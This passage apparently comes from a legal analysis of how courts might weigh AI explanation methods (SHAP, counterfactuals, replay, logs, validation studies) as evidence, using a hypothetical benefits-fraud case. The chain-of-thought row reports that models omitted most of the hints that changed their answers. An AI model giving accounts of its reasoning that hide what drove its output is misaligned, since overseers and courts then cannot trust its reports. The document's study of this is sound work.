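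| Counterfactual | That this version returns a different score after a stated change | No error for a fixed scoring model, since anyone with access can rerun it | Peer-reviewed; researchers disagree about which change to report, but not about whether it works | No known ruling on admissibility; the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that it may be a sufficient explanation |
| Chain of thought | What the model wrote | Two models left out 61% and 75% of the hints that had changed their answers | Many studies warn against treating it as a full account of the model's reasons | No known ruling |
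| Internal tracing | That part of the network contributed to the output, if an intervention confirms it | No error rate; useful insight for about a quarter of prompts in one early study | No common standards; few specialists can do it | No known ruling |
| Validation study | How often the model is wrong on cases like those in the test | Produces the error rate, with a confidence interval | Established statistics; standards depend on the field | Yes, for instance for DNA software in *People v Wakefield* |
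| Tamper-evident log | That nobody has changed an entry since a certain time | No publicly known collision for SHA-256; no error rate for false or missing entries | Published standards for hash functions, which specialists widely accept | Courts accept matching hashes as proof of a true copy; no known ruling on a complete log of an AI system |
| Replay | Whether the logged input gives the logged output again, and how often | Exact for the scoring model; a confidence interval for a language model | Easy to repeat; no standard number of runs | The judge in *Weber* used reruns to question Copilot's reliability |

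A judge should consider whether a method fits the question in dispute, not simply count the factors in its favour. SHAP, for example, has passed peer review, tens of thousands of papers cite it, and data scientists use it routinely. An expert could therefore use it to explain to the jury how the claimant's score compares with the average for all claimants. But SHAP would not fit the question of whether a smaller income mismatch would have kept the claimant below the threshold. The expert would have to rerun the model to answer that.

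The purpose of offering the language model's text also matters. The claimant's lawyer could offer the recommendation to show what the official read before he agreed. A reliable log would be enough for that, even if the text were false or did not report the model's real reasons. The prosecutor would have a much harder task if he offered the same text to prove that the claimant had undeclared wages. He would need the wage records, which would make the text unnecessary.

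The claimant's reruns are probably the easiest evidence to defend. Her expert compared the model's recommendations with and without the missing pages. The other side can repeat the experiment, and the comparison uses ordinary statistics. Because she gave the tribunal her plan before she started, nobody can accuse her of choosing the best runs. The authority could still argue that she used a later version of the model or different settings, so she should have the log to prove that she used the same ones.

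The prosecutor has no comparable evidence for the score. If most of the model's flags are wrong, a validation study would help the claimant more than the prosecutor. He could say that the score only explains why investigators opened her file. The judge might then ask why the jury needs to know this, since a number from a government computer could easily influence them. Without the score, the prosecutor would have to call the employer and ask who earned the wages.
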